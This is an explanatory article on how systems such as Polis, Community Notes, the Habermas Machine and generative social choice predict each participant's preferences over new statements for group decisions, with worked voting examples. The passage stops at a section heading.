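# Predicting each person's preferences over new statements for group decisions

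## Why would a group need to predict what each member thinks of a statement?

Preference prediction for group decisions means using a computer model to estimate how each member of a group would judge a text they have not read. A *statement* is a short text that the group might adopt, or that might represent part of the group on a short list. A *participant* is a person whose preferences the system has to predict and count. An *aggregation rule*, such as a voting rule, turns the predictions into one choice for the group.

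Researchers were predicting people's preferences for group decisions before language models could write usable prose. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on "virtual democracy", in which researchers learned people's preferences about dilemmas in driverless cars, food donation and kidney exchange. When a new decision came up, an algorithm predicted what each person would prefer and combined the predictions. Those systems chose from a fixed set of options, whereas a language model can write dozens of new ones in seconds. The two best-known systems that use this ability are the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, and the generative social choice of Fish and colleagues.

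People do not read at that speed. The best evidence on how much they will read comes from Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements when the list was short enough to finish, but only 15% when new statements kept arriving. Both percentages rest on an estimate of what was available when each person joined. Having 10% more statements was associated with only about 2% more votes per participant. The median first session lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one participant in ten came back for a second.

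Polis statements are also short, at most 140 characters. Suppose instead that a model writes 40 candidate paragraphs for a group of 50. If every member rated every paragraph, that would take 2,000 careful readings, and 2,000 more if the model revised the paragraphs in response to criticism.

### A table that is mostly empty

A participant's *utility* for a statement is a number that expresses how much they favour it, meaning how glad they would be to see the group adopt it or how well it captures their view. Utility can't be observed directly, so systems ask participants for ratings or rankings. A *rating* places one statement on a scale, say from 1 to 7, while a *ranking* puts several statements in order. Ratings carry more information, because they can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse. They also require a stronger assumption, that one person's 5 means roughly what another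 person's 5 means. Rankings avoid that assumption, but they don't show how strongly someone prefers their first choice to their second.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) organises the whole field around a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A star marks each cell where the participant's attitude is unknown. Stars accumulate because participants come and go, new statements keep arriving, and the list eventually becomes longer than anyone is willing to go through.

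A group can often manage with many missing ratings. Grossi describes algorithms that choose which statements to show to which people, then estimate a score for the whole group from the answers, much as a pollster does, without predicting any individual's view. If the group only wants the average support for each statement, a random sample of raters per statement is enough. But sampling can't score a statement that nobody has rated, and some aggregation rules need more than averages. For example, to apply a rule that protects the least satisfied member, the group has to know who that member is.

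### Filling the gaps from votes

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple method to fill in missing votes. It codes an agree vote as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0, and gives everyone who missed a statement the average of the votes that statement received. If 60% of voters agreed and 40% disagreed, everyone else gets +0.2, however they voted on other statements. The software then uses principal component analysis to compress the table of votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and sorts the points into two to five opinion groups. Filling in averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the middle of the map, so Polis moves them back out. For example, it doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements. The analysis excludes participants with fewer than seven votes.

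Polis uses the groups to find common ground. It estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities together, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to like it. The group estimates are a useful summary but a poor prediction of what any one person thinks. The grouping itself is also somewhat unreliable. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes, he found the same number of groups that Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations.

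Community Notes comes closer to predicting individuals. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the programme's first name), model the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as a sum:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and the note term $i_n$ is the note's overall appeal. The last term multiplies two hidden factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Nobody labels these factors; the fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the known ratings, and in practice they tend to correlate with political viewpoint.

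In an invented example, the constant is 0.4, the rater term is 0.1, the note term is 0.2 and the note factor is 0.6. A rater with factor 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.0, which means "helpful". An equally lenient rater on the other side, with factor −0.5, gets 0.4, which leans towards "not helpful". The formula gives a different prediction for each person, including one for every star in the table.

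Wojcik and colleagues fit the model by minimising the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the constant, rater and note terms than on the factors. The model therefore attributes as much of the pattern as possible to viewpoint, and a note gets a high note term only when raters of different viewpoints like it. X uses only the note term, not the predicted ratings, to decide whether to publish a note. The term must reach 0.4, a threshold that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still gives.

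This works even when most raters have not rated most notes. The pilot had 7,544 raters and 15,368 notes, but only about one in 720 of the possible ratings had been made, and the median note had four. Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, because the fit was too noisy otherwise. The dataset has since grown much larger. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports a fit that covered 1.57 million notes and 672,000 raters after filtering.

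A larger matrix doesn't help predict ratings of a new statement. Without ratings, only the penalty affects a new note's term and factor, and it pulls both to zero. The formula reduces to μ + $i_u$, which varies between raters only by their leniency. Each rater therefore gets the same prediction for every new note, and forty new candidates would tie. Polis has the same problem because it fills in missing votes with the column's average, and a new statement's column has no votes to average. New raters are also hard to predict. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the penalty holds a new rater's factor near zero, so the algorithm treats the rater as politically neutral until enough ratings arrive.

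### What reading the text adds

A model that processes the text of a statement can predict votes on it before anyone has voted. If Chloe has voted against three proposals for longer opening hours, she will probably dislike a fourth that is worded differently. Remesh, a commercial platform for large group discussions, was an early user of this approach. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), it combined hidden factors like those in Community Notes with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives Remesh's reported accuracy on unseen votes as 75 to 80%. The Polis team had avoided language processing since 2012 because they thought it too crude for short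 texts. By 2023 they had changed their minds, and one use they listed for language models was predicting a participant's vote on an unseen statement from the votes already cast.

Grossi objects to filling in cells because it attributes to people attitudes they never agreed to. Having the members vote on a few finalists partly answers this objection, though the predictions still decide which texts become finalists. His other worry is harder to answer. Nobody can retrace a large language model's computation by hand, so a participant who doubts the entry in their row has no practical way to check it.

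The standard tool for scoring texts is the *reward model*: a language model that researchers have altered to put out a single number instead of more text, and trained on human judgements. AI companies use reward models to teach chatbots which answers people like. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People see two texts and pick the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links those picks to the scores. If text *a* has score *r(a)* and text *b* has score *r(b)*, the probability that a person picks *a* is

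$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person picks *a* over *b* depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point for *a* gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual picks as likely as possible. Each pick of *a* over *b* adds a penalty of $\ln(1 + e^{r(b)-r(a)})$, which is close to zero when *a* scores far above *b* and grows steadily as *b* scores further above *a*.

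An ordinary reward model takes a text and returns one score for everybody. A *preference model* for group decisions has to take a participant as well as a statement, so that it can predict what each person thinks of that statement.

### Three people, three statements

Ana, Ben and Chloe sit on a library committee that can back one of three proposals: open on Sundays, buy more children's books, or repair the roof. Suppose their true ratings, from 1 to 7, are as follows.

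| | Sunday | Books | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| **Lowest** | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Books wins by mean rating. Roof wins by the rating of the worst-off person, since nobody rates it below 4. Sunday wins by the Schulze method.

The Schulze method is a voting rule for rankings. It first counts, for each pair of statements, how many people prefer one to the other. Ana and Ben prefer Sunday to both Books and Roof, so Sunday beats each of them by two to one. Ana and Chloe prefer Books to Roof, so Books beats Roof by two to one. When one statement beats all the others head to head, as Sunday does here, it wins without any further steps.

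The Schulze method resolves cycles in majority preferences by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest link. Suppose that in a group of nine, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The chain from A to C through B has links of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6. The only chain from C to A is the direct win, with strength 5, so A ranks above C. The same comparison puts A above B (7 against 5) and B above C (6 against 5). A therefore wins, and the narrowest victory in the cycle, C's win over A, is in effect overridden.

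The Schulze method also suits machine-written candidates, which often include near copies. If a model produces a second version of a statement and everybody ranks the two versions next to each other, the second version neither splits the statement's support nor multiplies it. Revel and Pénigaud report that the Habermas Machine uses the method because of this property, called independence of clones.

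Three reasonable rules have produced three different winners, and each requires different information from the table. Choosing by the mean requires only the average at the bottom of each column, while the worst-off rule requires individual cells and the Schulze method requires the order of the scores within every row.

### Why one pooled reward model will not do

Pooling everyone's comparisons, fitting a single reward model and adopting the text that scores highest would be much simpler, but the model would make the same prediction for every member. The committee's pool holds nine comparisons, three from each member. Sunday beats Books in two out of three, Sunday beats Roof in two out of three, and Books beats Roof in two out of three. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives Sunday a score of about 0.47, Books 0 and Roof −0.47, which means a 61% probability that a member prefers Sunday to Books.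 The model predicts this for Ana and also for Chloe, who rated Sunday 1 and Books 7.

Different committees can produce the same pile of comparisons. The same nine would result if two people ranked Sunday first, Books second and Roof third, and one person ranked them in the opposite order. The dissenter in that committee wants the roof repaired, while the dissenter in the real one wants children's books. No improvement in the fitting can recover this difference, because it was lost when the names were removed.

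Pooling also fixes the aggregation rule without anyone choosing it. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when the reward model is free to give each text any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks texts by Borda count. Under this old voting rule, a statement earns a point from each voter for every statement that voter places below it. On the committee, that gives Sunday 4 points, Books 3 and Roof 2. If Ben then moves Roof below Books, Sunday and Books tie at 4 points each, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two they prefer. In a committee of five, suppose three members rank Sunday first, Books second and Roof third, and the other two rank Books first, Roof second and Sunday third. Books scores 7 and Sunday 6, so the pooled model puts Books on top even though three of the five members have Sunday as their first choice.

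Books could be a reasonable choice, since everyone on that committee ranks it first or second, and a group might well choose Borda count deliberately. But with a pooled model, the group gets Borda count by default and can't switch to the worst-off rule or the Schulze method afterwards, because pooling discards the rows those rules need. The Borda result also assumes that everyone contributes the same comparisons. If Ana compares ten times as many pairs as Chloe, she contributes ten times as many entries to the pooled data.

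Ge and colleagues test pooled fitting against two requirements from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every voter prefers one text to another, the result ranks it higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, then it is the result. Pooled fitting already fails the second requirement in the example of the five-person committee. For *linear* reward functions, which score each text by a weighted sum of its features, Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate both.

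A model trained on people's choices can violate Pareto optimality by ranking one text above another even when every voter prefers the second. The proof uses three texts with clearly different features and a near copy of each. Every voter prefers one of the copies, *c′*, to its original, *c*, but the two are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the total penalty. The comparisons among dissimilar texts, on which voters disagree, therefore determine the model's weights, and those weights place *c* above *c′*. This happens even when every voter has ranked all the texts, so collecting more comparisons from the same people would not fix it.

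The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they arise. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas training a real reward model usually adjusts them too. With unrestricted scores, the Pareto failure disappears because Borda count respects unanimity, but the majority failure remains. The linear case is still a concern for a group choosing among machine-written drafts, because drafts of the same statement are the kind of near copies the proof relies on.

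Ge and colleagues propose a fix that keeps a single linear function but chooses it with a voting rule instead of a summed penalty. They also mention an approach that researchers had already used elsewhere, which is to infer a complete ranking for each voter from that voter's own answers and then hold a vote using those rankings. On a finite list of statements, every standard voting rule respects unanimity, and the Schulze method also follows consistent majorities. These guarantees apply to the inferred rankings, which reflect what Ana, Ben and Chloe each prefer only if the model can distinguish between them.

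## How does the Habermas Machine predict each participant's ranking?

The Habermas Machine predicts everybody's preferences with one shared language model. To predict what Ana thinks of a statement, the system gives the model the question, Ana's paragraph explaining her view, and the statement. The model returns a score. To predict what Ben thinks, the system replaces Ana's paragraph with Ben's. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. This is an example of *conditioning*, which means giving a shared model information about a person so that its predictions differ from person to person.

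### The 2022 predecessor

DeepMind researchers worked out the method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), two years before they published the Habermas Machine. They put people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked them political questions. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, then wrote candidate statements based on the group's opinions, and the members rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 7.

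A second copy of Chinchilla became the reward model. Its input is a short template with labelled sections for the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement. An extra final layer converts the network's output into a single number, the person's predicted agreement with the statement. The model that writes the statements receives the whole group's opinions, but the reward model receives only one at a time. Scoring 16 candidates for five people therefore takes 80 predictions.

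One of the questions was whether to ban smoking in the home. One participant wrote that the government had no business doing so, and another that smoking should be banned everywhere, including in homes. The system selected a statement that supported a ban in public places but not in the home. The first participant strongly agreed with it and the second somewhat disagreed. A good reward model has to give this statement a high score when it is paired with the first opinion and a low score when it is paired with the second, even though the model has no earlier data on either person.

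The training data came from 1,524 people, who usually rated six candidates per question. They rated every candidate twice, in a different order each time, so that Bakker and colleagues could check whether participants were paying attention. The researchers measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They removed everyone below 0.6, which left 1,028 people, about two-thirds.

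Suppose someone rates the six candidate statements 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 2. These ratings form 15 pairs. One pair is a tie, which doesn't show which statement the person prefers. Five more pairs differ by a single point, and Bakker and colleagues dropped these as well because the model trained faster and predicted better without them. This person would contribute the remaining nine pairs. Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 pairs, or about ten for each person whose ratings the researchers kept.

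The model then learns to predict which statement in each pair the person preferred. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and penalty as an ordinary reward model, but the score of a statement *a* is now $r(q, o, a)$, where *q* is the question and *o* is the person's opinion. The penalty (the cross-entropy loss) is 0.11 if the model gave the person's actual choice a 90% chance and 2.30 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. A pooled reward model had to give Ana and Chloe the same 61% chance of preferring Sunday opening to children's books. With their opinions in the input, the predicted chance can be high for Ana and low for Chloe.

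Bakker and colleagues tested the reward model on questions and people that were not in its training data. It beat six simple rules, such as always picking the longer statement or picking the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. They show its accuracy in a chart but don't state the number in the text. They report that accuracy rose by only about 1% between the first and second rounds, although the second round increased the number of pairs by more than half.

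### Combining the predicted scores

The 2022 system combined the scores with a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns a list of individual utilities into one number for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of these functions with a single adjustable setting, α:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the utilities of the group's *n* members, and α controls how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* utilities. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest utility in the group.

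On the library committee, Ana, Ben and Chloe rated children's books 6, 3 and 7, and all three rated the roof 4. The roof therefore scores 4 at every α. Children's books score 5.3 at α = 0, 5.0 at α = 1 and 4.1 at α = 4, so they win each time. At α = 5 their score falls to 3.9 and the roof wins. A group could in principle set α to choose its own compromise between average satisfaction and protection for the worst-off member, without retraining anything.

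Changing α had no reliable effect. Bakker and colleagues had the system select statements by the mean of the predicted scores, by their product or by each statement's lowest predicted score. Participants then rated the selected statements. If α worked as intended, selecting by the lowest predicted score should have led to the highest minimum ratings. Instead, the only difference distinguishable from chance was that selecting by the mean led to higher minimum ratings than selecting by the lowest predicted score.

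Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied person a lot, so the three methods give similar results. The smoking statement is consistent with this. Its four ratings were 5, 7, 3 and 7, compared with 4, 6, 2 and 4 for a statement from the same fine-tuned generator without the selection step, so both its average and its lowest rating were higher.

The training method may also have contributed. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same person, so adding 2 to every score for Ben would change neither the loss nor any prediction about his choices. Every statement's mean would rise by the same amount, so the statement with the highest mean would stay the same, but the one with the highest minimum could change. If the model predicted the committee's true ratings exactly, except that all of Ben's were 2 points too high, the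 lowest score for Books would rise from 3 to 5 and Books would replace the roof as the winner. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were comparable between people, but pairwise training doesn't ensure this.

### From opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by keeping only the order of each person's scores. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people. Participants met online in groups of about five and discussed three questions in an hour, without talking to each other directly. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure for each question as follows.

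1. Each participant privately writes an opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A fine-tuned 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements based on the group's opinions.
3. The reward model scores every candidate for every participant, and the system sorts each participant's scores into a predicted ranking.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
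5. Participants read these winners, rate them and rank them. A second Schulze election, this time with the real rankings, picks the group's statement.
6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques, together with the original opinions, to write and select revised statements. Participants rank those too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

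Participants saw four statements at a time, according to *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials. If each of the four came from its own batch of 16, the system wrote 64 candidates and made 320 predictions for a group of five. It used the predictions to choose which four statements to show, and participants then voted to choose the winner.

The second election limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If the model misjudges Chloe and includes a statement she dislikes, she can rank it last. But if the model wrongly eliminates the statement she would have liked best, she never sees it. She can still use her critique to say what is missing.

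### What "personalized" means here

The scoring model, which Tessler and colleagues call a "personalized reward model", has one set of weights for all participants, and only its input differs from person to person. The system couldn't have trained a separate model for each participant in these experiments, because when it makes its first predictions about someone, that person has written one paragraph and hasn't yet rated or ranked any statements.

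The Habermas Machine can predict how a new person will rank new statements on a new question because its model receives all three as text. Community Notes, however, has to wait for ratings before it can place a new rater or a new note.

The drawback is that the model uses only what the person wrote, so two people who write the same paragraph get the same predicted ranking, however much they differ in other ways. If someone supports a higher minimum wage but would never accept a regional one, and doesn't say so, the prediction can only rest on what people who wrote similar things tended to prefer. In the second round, the model also receives the person's critique. Tessler and colleagues don't list the ranking the person has just made among the inputs, although it is direct evidence of the person's preferences.

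The Habermas Machine's reward model has 1.4 billion weights, while the one from 2022 had 70 billion. The 2022 study had already suggested that a small model could do well. Bakker and colleagues rebuilt their whole system with 1.4-billion-weight models, trained on the data they had collected with the large ones. Groups preferred the large system's statements to the small system's 59% of the time, but they preferred the small system's statements to those of a large model that had only been given instructions or examples about 75% of the time.

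The training data also changed. Participants now ranked the statements, and the researchers converted each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four statements gives six pairs. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula as before, but added a second training task, predicting whether people rated a statement's quality as high or low. Tessler and colleagues report that 2,473 people in 578 groups contributed training data, on 1,630 questions. A later essay by members of the same team gives the number of people as 2,110. The main article gives no accuracy figure for the reward model, so most of the evidence for its predictions is how much people liked the statements it helped to select.

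### How people judged the statements

The best-known experiment compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write good group statements and promised them a bonus, worth up to about half their basic pay, for statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

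The machine's 12-point lead is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. The comparison also left out the critique stage, so it tested only the machine's first attempt. People tended to favour longer statements, and the machine's averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, so length may explain part of the result. Tessler and colleagues still found that participants agreed more with the machine's statements after adjusting for length. The machine also took seconds rather than the minutes the mediators needed, which would matter more to most organisers than its lead.

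The critique stage helped. In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. After everyone had written critiques, two versions of the machine generated new statements, one with the critiques and one without. Participants ranked the statements based on the critiques higher.

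Groups also moved closer together. Before and after the discussion, participants said whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise when 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statements.

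A system that selects statements for broad support could ignore minorities. To check for this, the researchers used text embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the people who disliked the first statement had more to criticise. This method measures only which side a text leans towards, so a statement could score as balanced and still leave out the minority's main reason.

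Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test whether this affected the results, the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, its members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their groups converged in the same way.

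### How much the predictions contribute

These experiments tested the whole system, so good results could come from the model that writes the statements, from the predicted rankings, or from both. Researchers separate such effects with an *ablation*, in which they remove one part at a time and see how much worse the system gets. *Habermas Machine* lists four versions: the full system, the fine-tuned writer without the simulated election, the simulated election with a writer that had no fine-tuning, and the writer with neither. The later essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the voting rule together, contributed most to the strong endorsement of the statements.

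The 2022 results support this on one measure but not on another. On questions that divided the group, the full 2022 system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds. Without the selection step, the fine-tuned writer did so in 32% of rounds, no better than a writer given only instructions or examples. All of the improvement in unanimous support therefore came from selecting among the candidates. But Bakker and colleagues found that fine-tuning the writer raised individual agreement ratings more than the selection step did. The selection step seems to have been most useful for finding statements that nobody objected to, as one would hope from a model that predicts each member separately.

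Neither ablation proves that predicting individual preferences improved the results. The versions without an election used a single statement from the writer, while the full system picked the best of 16. Any sensible way of discarding weak candidates would have improved the result, including a pooled reward model that gave everyone the same score. A better test, which none of the four versions provided, would keep the 16 candidates and the election but give the reward model opinions from a different group. If the winners were just as popular, the model would be selecting for good writing rather than for agreement among these particular people.

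Bakker and colleagues came close with another analysis, for which they had secretly left out one or two members' opinions when producing some of the statements. The excluded members agreed with these statements less than the included members did, by about half a point on the 7-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. So the 2022 system did tailor its statements to the people whose opinions it received. The analysis can't separate the writer's contribution to the tailoring from the reward model's, since both received those opinions.

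### Fine-tuned against prompted

A group building such a system today could skip the training and ask a general-purpose chatbot to predict the rankings. Tessler and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in 2024 and generally far more capable than the small Chinchilla model. *Habermas Machine* describes two ways they derived a ranking after giving Gemini the question and a participant's opinion. In the first, they also gave it all the candidates and asked it to rank them. In the second, they calculated how likely Gemini was to write each word of each candidate, then ranked the candidates by their average probability.

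Both methods predicted people's rankings better than chance, and both did significantly worse than the fine-tuned reward model. The same was true when the researchers combined the predicted rankings and compared the group results. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* attributes the small model's success mainly to its training on human preferences for this exact task. It had learned from thousands of comparisons by UK participants what people who write a certain kind of opinion tend to prefer, including habits that are hard to guess, such as how much they mind a compromise or favour a longer text.

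The comparison favoured the reward model in some ways. It had been trained on statements from the same family of language models and on rankings from the same kind of participants, and nobody knows how well it would do with another country's politics or another model's prose. The word-probability method was also an odd choice, since a person can agree strongly with a statement they would never have written. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old. The result shows that in 2024 a small amount of the right data helped more than using a much larger model, but not that a group today would need to fine-tune a model. Tessler and colleagues expected that fine-tuning a larger model would work better still.

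### Later work with the data and the design

Google DeepMind has published the questions and the human feedback from the project, so anyone can repeat the comparison with a newer model. Some researchers have reused the data for other purposes. For example, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses 301 of the questions and people's written opinions on them to study how robust machine-written consensus statements are. It leaves out the later stages, in which people ranked statements, so it doesn't test predicted rankings.

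The Habermas Machine writes whole statements and then uses predictions to select one, whereas the system in Blair and Larson (2025), *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, uses predictions while writing. At each step it considers several possible next words or word fragments and estimates how likely a language model representing each participant would be to write them. It then searches for the statement with the highest total score for the least satisfied participant. By this measure, its statements served that participant better than the Habermas Machine's did.

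However, Blair and Larson scored the statements with model probabilities rather than ratings from people. Their system searches for statements that do well on this kind of score, while the Habermas Machine was built to win people's approval, so the comparison favours their system. Tessler and colleagues also tried using probabilities from Gemini, which was one of the two methods that predicted people's rankings less well than the reward model. It is still unknown whether real participants would prefer the new statements.

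*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, uses AI agents to rank statements instead of a specially trained reward model. Its co-authors include Michiel Bakker from the original team. It describes a public website where each user has an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and then writes opinions and ranks candidate statements for them, even when they are away. The site combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking, where it stays until that user's agent moves it.

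The agents also rely on conditioning, but they use the notes instead of the participant's paragraph. Users can see and change everything their agent has done, including its rankings. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never saw their predicted rankings, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes showing people these predictions so that they can correct any they doubt, which would work only if they take the time to look.

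Early results from Low and colleagues suggest that notes about a person are not always enough to make an agent sound like them. Opinions in a discussion resembled each other more when agents wrote them on their own (average similarity 0.75) than when agents first interviewed their users about the topic (0.65), where 1 means the opinions' embeddings point in the same direction. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes about their users. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed may differ from the rest. Low and colleagues also warn that varied opinions are not necessarily faithful ones. But if an agent falls back on its language model's default views, its ranking will probably reflect the model's preferences more than the user's.

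## How does generative social choice predict each participant's rating?

Generative social choice predicts ratings by giving a general-purpose chatbot model a participant's survey answers and asking it how that person would answer one more question. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o without training it further and with the same weights for everybody, so the predictions rely on conditioning, as in the Habermas Machine. The method in *Generative Social Choice* produces a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent a larger group whose members disagree, rather than one statement for the whole group.

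### Prove first, then test

Voting theorists can prove what a voting rule guarantees, but nobody can prove much about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues split the problem in two. First they assume that a model answers certain questions perfectly, and prove what a procedure that relies on those answers guarantees. Then they put the same questions to a real model and measure how close its answers come to perfect. The proofs don't depend on any particular model, so they will still hold when better models arrive.

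The procedure uses two kinds of queries. The correct answer to a *discriminative query* about participant *i* and statement α is $u_i(\alpha)$, the participant's utility for that statement. This is the kind of query that a preference model has to answer.

A *generative query* asks for a new statement. It takes a set of participants *S* and a number *r*, and returns

$$\text{Gen}(S, r) = \underset{\alpha \in U}{\text{argmax}} \; \text{max}_{(r)} \{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

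Here *U* is every possible statement on the topic, and $\text{max}_{(r)}$ is the *r*th-highest utility in the set. With *r* = 1, the query looks for the statement with the highest rating from any one person, regardless of how the others rate it. With *r* equal to the size of *S*, it looks for the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. If the library committee's three proposals were the only possible statements, *r* = 3 would return the roof, which nobody rated below 4, and *r* = 2 would return children's books, whose second-highest rating is 6.

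### From survey answers to a predicted rating

Fish and colleagues have tried the method on two topics, but each version of their paper reports only one. The 2023 version reports a survey on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The current version instead reports a survey on abortion policy, which used a newer model and a finer rating scale. The *Journal of the ACM* published the paper in 2026, according to co-author Ariel Procaccia's list of publications.

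In the abortion survey, 100 US residents each answered ten questions. The first four asked how often they thought about abortion and how it made them feel, whether it should be legal and when, where their beliefs came from, and what kind of case left them unsure. The fifth asked for their position in exactly three sentences. The other five each asked how well a statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") through 3 ("well") to 6 ("exceptionally"). After each rating, participants explained what they agreed with, what they disagreed with and what was missing. GPT-4o had written the five statements without seeing anyone's answers.

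To predict how a participant would rate a new statement, the system puts that person's whole questionnaire into one prompt. The free-text answers come first, followed by the five ratings with their explanations. The system then adds an eleventh question, asking for a rating of the new statement, and leaves the answer blank. The instructions describe GPT-4o's task as helping someone fill out a long survey by guessing their next answer.

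The free text shows the model what the participant believes, and the earlier ratings also show how they use the scale. Some people give a 6 to anything they broadly support, while others save it for statements they could have written themselves. A few rated examples can therefore help the model without any training.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, meaning a word, part of a word or single character. Here the answer is one digit, so the model's output amounts to a probability for each rating from 0 to 6. The system multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected rating. In an invented example, GPT-4o gives these probabilities for two participants and the same statement:

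| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Tom | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 3.8 |

Maya's expected rating is (0.1 × 3) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 6) = 4.4. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so a system that used only that would tie them. The expected rating puts Maya ahead because the model predicts that she is more likely to give a rating above 4 than below it.

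The procedure repeatedly has to pick the 20 people who like a statement best. With only seven possible ratings, at least 15 of the 100 people would share a rating, and the procedure would often have to choose among tied people arbitrarily. Expected ratings can take any value between 0 and 6, so exact ties are rare.

Taking the mean discards the model's uncertainty. If the model predicts that a participant is equally likely to answer 0 or 6, the expected rating is 3, the same as for someone who will almost certainly answer 3. The mean also depends on the numbers attached to the labels. Fish and colleagues point out that their procedure uses only the order of the ratings, so it shouldn't matter whether "exceptionally" counts as 6 or as 10, but this is true only of people's real ratings. An even chance of 4 or 6 has the same mean as a guaranteed 5, and would have a higher one if the top number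 were 10.

### How well the predictions matched real ratings

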